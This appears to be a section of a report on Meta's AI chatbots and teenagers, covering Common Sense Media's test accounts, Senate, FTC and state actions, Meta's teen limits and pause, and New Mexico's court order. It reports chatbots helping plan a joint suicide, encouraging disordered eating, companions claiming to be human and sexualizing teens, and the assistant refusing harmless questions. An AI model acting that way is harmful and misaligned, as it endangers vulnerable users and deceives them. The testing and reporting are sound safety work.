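On 28 August Common Sense Media released a risk assessment of Meta AI, this time focused mainly on self-harm. Its staff worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, which studies mental health and technology. They posed as teenagers on test accounts, some with a stated age of 14, and raised subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, drugs and sex. They tested Meta AI in its standalone app and on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

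*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), the organization's evidence to a Senate subcommittee, reports that only about one in five conversations in which a prompt clearly contained self-harm or suicide content led to an appropriate crisis response. Torney does not give the number of conversations, so it is hard to tell how precise this share is. In some chats, Meta AI took part in planning a joint suicide. It also encouraged disordered eating, and its memory feature stored a tester's weight goals and brought them up again later. Yet it often refused to answer harmless questions about friendship or growing up.

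The results on sexual content were better than the publicity suggested. Common Sense Media's full assessment, *Meta AI*, found that the filters for teen accounts were "much better" than before Meta's fixes but did not always stop explicit role-play. They also missed a tester's description of a teacher's sexual misconduct, which contained few explicit words. Torney told the senators that the problem "has not been fixed", which is harsher than the assessment.

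The assessment used "Meta AI" for both the assistant and the whole range of products, so it tells us less about user-built characters than its title might suggest. It linked the memory problem to Meta AI in general. It used "companions" for both user-built and Meta-built characters, but the ones it named, Big sis Billie and "Older bro Zach", were Meta's own. Companions claimed to be real, and one claimed to have seen the tester in a school hallway. Companions also gave weight-loss advice to a tester who described being dangerously thin, and sometimes started role-play about drugs. Zach was the assessment's example of a companion that sent teen accounts sexualized pictures of itself. None of the main findings can be attributed to a particular user-built character, and the one-in-five figure does not separate characters from the assistant.

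Common Sense Media rated both the Meta AI assistant and its companions "Unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1200* classes the results as structured testing, not confirmed harm to an identified user. Like the Journal's conversations, the test results do not show how often real teenagers encountered such failures. Torney said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results.

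Common Sense Media sent Meta its findings two business days before publication. Torney said that only Meta's crisis communications team replied, whereas other AI companies usually send their safety staff. Meta said repeatedly that it had fixed the problems, but on 12 September the testers again got harmful replies about eating disorders. When Common Sense Media published another test in November, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the test predated "important updates" for teens.

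## Government action and Meta's changes, August 2025 to December 2026

### Demands for documents

On 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published the leaked standards, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. He wrote to Zuckerberg that it would examine whether Meta's chatbots enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children", and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards (Hawley, 2025).

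Hawley asked for every draft and version of the Content Risk Standards, a list of the products they governed, and documents showing who had decided to remove the passages on children. He also asked what Meta did when it didn't know a user's age, a gap the Journal's tests had pointed to in the teen version of Meta AI. He set a deadline of 19 September. Hawley wrote as a committee chair but did not issue a subpoena, so Meta could have refused without immediate legal consequences. It is unclear what the company handed over.

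On 18 August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation into whether AI Studio and Character.AI had been deceptively marketed as mental health tools. He issued civil investigative demands, which are written orders for documents or answers that a court can enforce. The Consumer Federation of America had raised a similar issue in its June complaint about therapist characters.

Other states wrote letters about chatbots. In August 2025, a coalition co-led by the Illinois Attorney General called on major AI companies to keep their chatbots from having sexually inappropriate conversations with children. A second letter that year dealt with chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Such letters are not legally binding, but the officials who sign them can sue under state consumer law.

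Senator Markey made the broadest demand in his letter of 8 September. He wanted Meta to keep minors off all its chatbots, including the general assistant, until it could show that the chatbots were safe. He had first asked for this in 2023. He wrote that Meta's reply that year had confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations, and he now asked it to commit to stopping. He also asked whether a chatbot would end or flag a conversation if the user said they were under 13. Markey requested answers by 29 September, but a single senator cannot force a company to give them. Meta did not adopt his main proposal and kept its assistant open to teens.

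The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed with an inquiry on 11 September, Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. It sent orders to seven companies, counting Meta and Instagram separately. The FTC used its 6(b) authority, which lets it demand information for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It asked how the companies made money from engagement, what they did to limit use by children, and how they developed and approved characters. The state attorneys general had not asked about character approval in May. The FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study so far.

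### Interim limits and a plan for parents

At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teens. It also restricted which characters teens could use. Meta described these limits as interim, and they did not affect adults.

By October 2025, Meta's standard description of its product included limits on teens' use of AI characters. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that teens could use only "a limited group of AI characters" on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Mosseri and Wang did not say whether users had built any of these characters.

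Most of the post, dated 17 October, was about things Meta had not built yet. It promised parents three controls:

- a switch to turn off their teen's one-on-one chats with characters;
- a way to block particular characters;
- a view of the topics their teen discussed with characters and with Meta AI.

Character chats would stay on unless a parent turned them off, and parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Meta planned to release the controls on Instagram "early next year", first in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. At the time of the post, parents could already see whether their teen was chatting with characters and limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day.

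That week Meta had also introduced a new standard for replies to teens, based on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Meta wanted its AIs to avoid answers that would feel out of place in a film suitable for that age. Many such films contain romance, so the standard alone would probably not have ruled out the kissing scenes that Meta's teen assistant had allowed in April. The restriction on characters' subjects was more likely to do so.

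California had meanwhile adopted a law that addresses one of the failures Reuters found. Senate Bill 243, signed on 13 October 2025 and in force from January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Meta's characters, which have names, faces and long-term memory, appear to fit this definition. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is artificial. Unlike the interim limits, this requirement also protects adults. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours by default.

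### The pause on teen access

On 23 January 2026 Meta added a note to the October post saying it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally", starting in the coming weeks and lasting until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given Meta a teen's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology suspected of being teens.

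This measure went much further than the October limits because teens also lost access to the approved characters on homework and hobbies, though they could still use Meta AI. According to Oreskovic (2026), adults kept access to the characters, including those other users had built.

The pause also disrupted the October plan, because two of the three promised controls were for managing teens' access to characters, which teens were about to lose. Meta said the controls would apply to the new version when it came. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the new characters would stick to education, sport and hobbies. Meta had listed the same subjects in October as the limit already in place, so it is hard to tell from this what would be new.

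Meta said it wanted to concentrate on the new version. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), noted that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children. New Mexico's trial was to start ten days after the announcement. Meta did not connect the pause with either case, though the timing suggests a link.

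Meta seems to have carried out the pause, judging by the restrictions described on its help page for parents. These restrictions cover only new chats, so it is not entirely clear whether the pause also applies to conversations teens had already begun.

On 16 April 2026 Meta revised Mosseri and Wang's October post again, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the film industry body behind the American ratings. The post now says that the MPA did not help design Meta's settings, does not rate anything on Instagram and does not endorse the result, and that Meta only drew "inspiration" from the association's public guidelines. The revision announced no change to what the chatbots could tell teens, but it made the comparison with film ratings less useful to parents, who could no longer assume that film raters had checked how Meta applied the guidelines.

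In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teen's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Common Sense Media's testers had found that the assistant failed in such conversations.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico had sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before AI Studio existed. The state claimed that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the safety of its platforms. It also claimed that the platforms were a public nuisance, which in law is a condition that harms a community at large and that a court can order the defendant to fix.

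Neither claim originally concerned chatbots, and Meta fought to keep its chatbot records out of the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Meta lost at a hearing on 7 November 2025, though it was not yet clear which records it would have to produce.

In January 2026, New Mexico cited some of Meta's internal messages in a state filing. In them, Meta's safety staff objected to building companionship chatbots that included sexual and romantic talk, and were especially worried about romantic scenarios between adults and minors. According to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, the documents included nothing written by Zuckerberg. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The messages support what unnamed employees had told the Journal about the staff warnings,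 but the evidence of Zuckerberg's role still consists of what other people said about him.

In the first of the trial's two phases, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the claims about misleading statements. It found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The violations represented young New Mexicans who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, so the total can't be read as a penalty for chatbots. Meta said it would appeal, News From The States reported.

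Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots had violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure was the worst result, and it can't be compared directly with Meta's 0.02% because testers were trying to provoke violations. It is still some evidence against Meta's suggestion that only hours of manipulation could produce such failures.

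### The chatbot order

In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court heard the nuisance claim without a jury. He ruled for the state on 6 August 2026 and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for young people's mental health treatment. He also ordered changes to the platforms, which the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) lists.

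In three paragraphs on chatbots, Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how often teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools, but "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found it "reasonably expected" that teenagers and others would use them mischievously or maliciously. Meta had made much the same complaint about the Journal's testers in 2025. Under Biedscheid's reasoning, that complaint is no excuse, because a company that knows its users will push a chatbot past its limits has to design for that.

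He then ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. The order is stricter than both the leaked standards, which had allowed romance short of explicit sex, and Meta's April 2025 fix. On a strict reading of "prevent", Meta would be in breach even if only one response in 5,000 to teens were sexual.

A second part of the order requires Meta to stop adult users in New Mexico from interacting with a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with anyone under 18. That would rule out the high-school-aged characters that Meta had left available for adult role-play after the Journal's report. Taken literally, "discusses" would also cover a woman telling a chatbot that she was abused at fifteen, and the order contains no exception for such a conversation.

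Biedscheid was more cautious about other features. He refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, which he did not discuss in the chatbot paragraphs. The different treatment fits Evelyn Douek's distinction between hosting content and producing it, although he did not draw that distinction himself.

The order has several limits:

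- Biedscheid applied his platform orders to Facebook and Instagram and excluded WhatsApp, where people could also chat with characters.
- Meta has to know who is under 18. Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law kept him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children to check their ages. He mostly adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".
- He declined to appoint a monitor. Meta must instead file progress reports every June and December, and the state can return to court if it falls short.

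Meta's obligations last for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Meta said it would appeal, and the Associated Press story in Education Week (2026) noted that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total award at $942 million. Its list of the court's reforms does not include the chatbot ban.

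### The end of character creation

On 10 August, four days after the ruling, Meta added a notice to its original AI Studio announcement. People could no longer create characters or edit existing ones. Meta said it was focusing on "the next generation of experiences powered by Muse Spark", its newer AI model. The company gave no safety reason and did not mention New Mexico.

Existing characters and chats stayed active, and Meta said it was moving them to its "latest model infrastructure". Builders had written and tested their characters' instructions on an older model. If the retired teacher's maths tutor starts giving full answers after the move, instead of asking pupils to try a step first, only Meta can correct it. Since August, she has been unable to add a firmer instruction or a new example response.

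The freeze stops people from adding new impersonators and invented therapists to the catalogue through AI Studio, but Meta would still have to find and remove the existing ones.

### Settlements without a chatbot rule

On 26 August Meta settled with most of the other states over claims that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to children. A federal judge entered the agreement as a court judgment the same day. Meta (2026) put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years. Its list of new protections for under-18s includes a two-hour daily limit, a block between midnight and 6 am, muted notifications in school hours and hidden like counts, but no rule on chatbots.

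New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, noticed the omission and told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped a national deal would match his state's ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions with minors. He was already drafting a state bill on chatbots. Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said chatbots posed "a comparable concern" to social media.

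Texas made its own deal with Meta, worth more than $1 billion. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, Texas had not joined the federal case or sued Meta separately. The terms Paxton announced covered age checks, time limits and notifications. It is unclear whether his investigation of AI Studio continued.

The multistate settlement still matters for characters, because the January pause depends on Meta recognizing teens who say they are adults. The agreement sets ceilings on how many users aged 13 to 17 Meta may wrongly classify as 18 or over:

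| Age-checking method | Aged 13 to 15 | Aged 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products, within a year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods, first year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods, second year | 5% | 10% |

Using its own methods, Meta could mistake 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 for adults in the first year and still comply. If it uses the same classification for AI characters, those teenagers could keep chatting with the characters. The error limits don't count teens who deliberately get around the check, so the real number treated as adults could be higher.

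### The position in December 2026

Meta delivered some oversight in the autumn of 2026, mostly for its assistant. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported on 5 October that parents would be able to see the topics their children asked about, but not the conversations. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the tools as global and said they also let parents restrict what teens did in the app. In November, Meta began extending its age detection for Meta AI worldwide. According to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026), the system moves users it estimates to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts, even if they signed up as adults.

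There is no public sign that teens have regained access to characters, ten months after Meta called the pause temporary. Meta has not announced the release of the new version that was supposed to end the pause, and the August notice about Muse Spark does not mention characters for teens. Without teen access to characters, the view of a teen's topics is the only one of the three promised controls that is currently useful.

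Adults can still chat with the characters that users built before 10 August. The Community Standards and the Meta AI Terms of Service presumably still apply to those chats. It is less clear whether the AI Studio policies do, because they governed building and publishing, which users can no longer do. Meta's August notice named no replacement.

Some version of the revised Content Risk Standards, which Meta declined to release, may still apply to the model's replies. Under Biedscheid's schedule, Meta's first progress report in New Mexico is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal has suspended the deadline.
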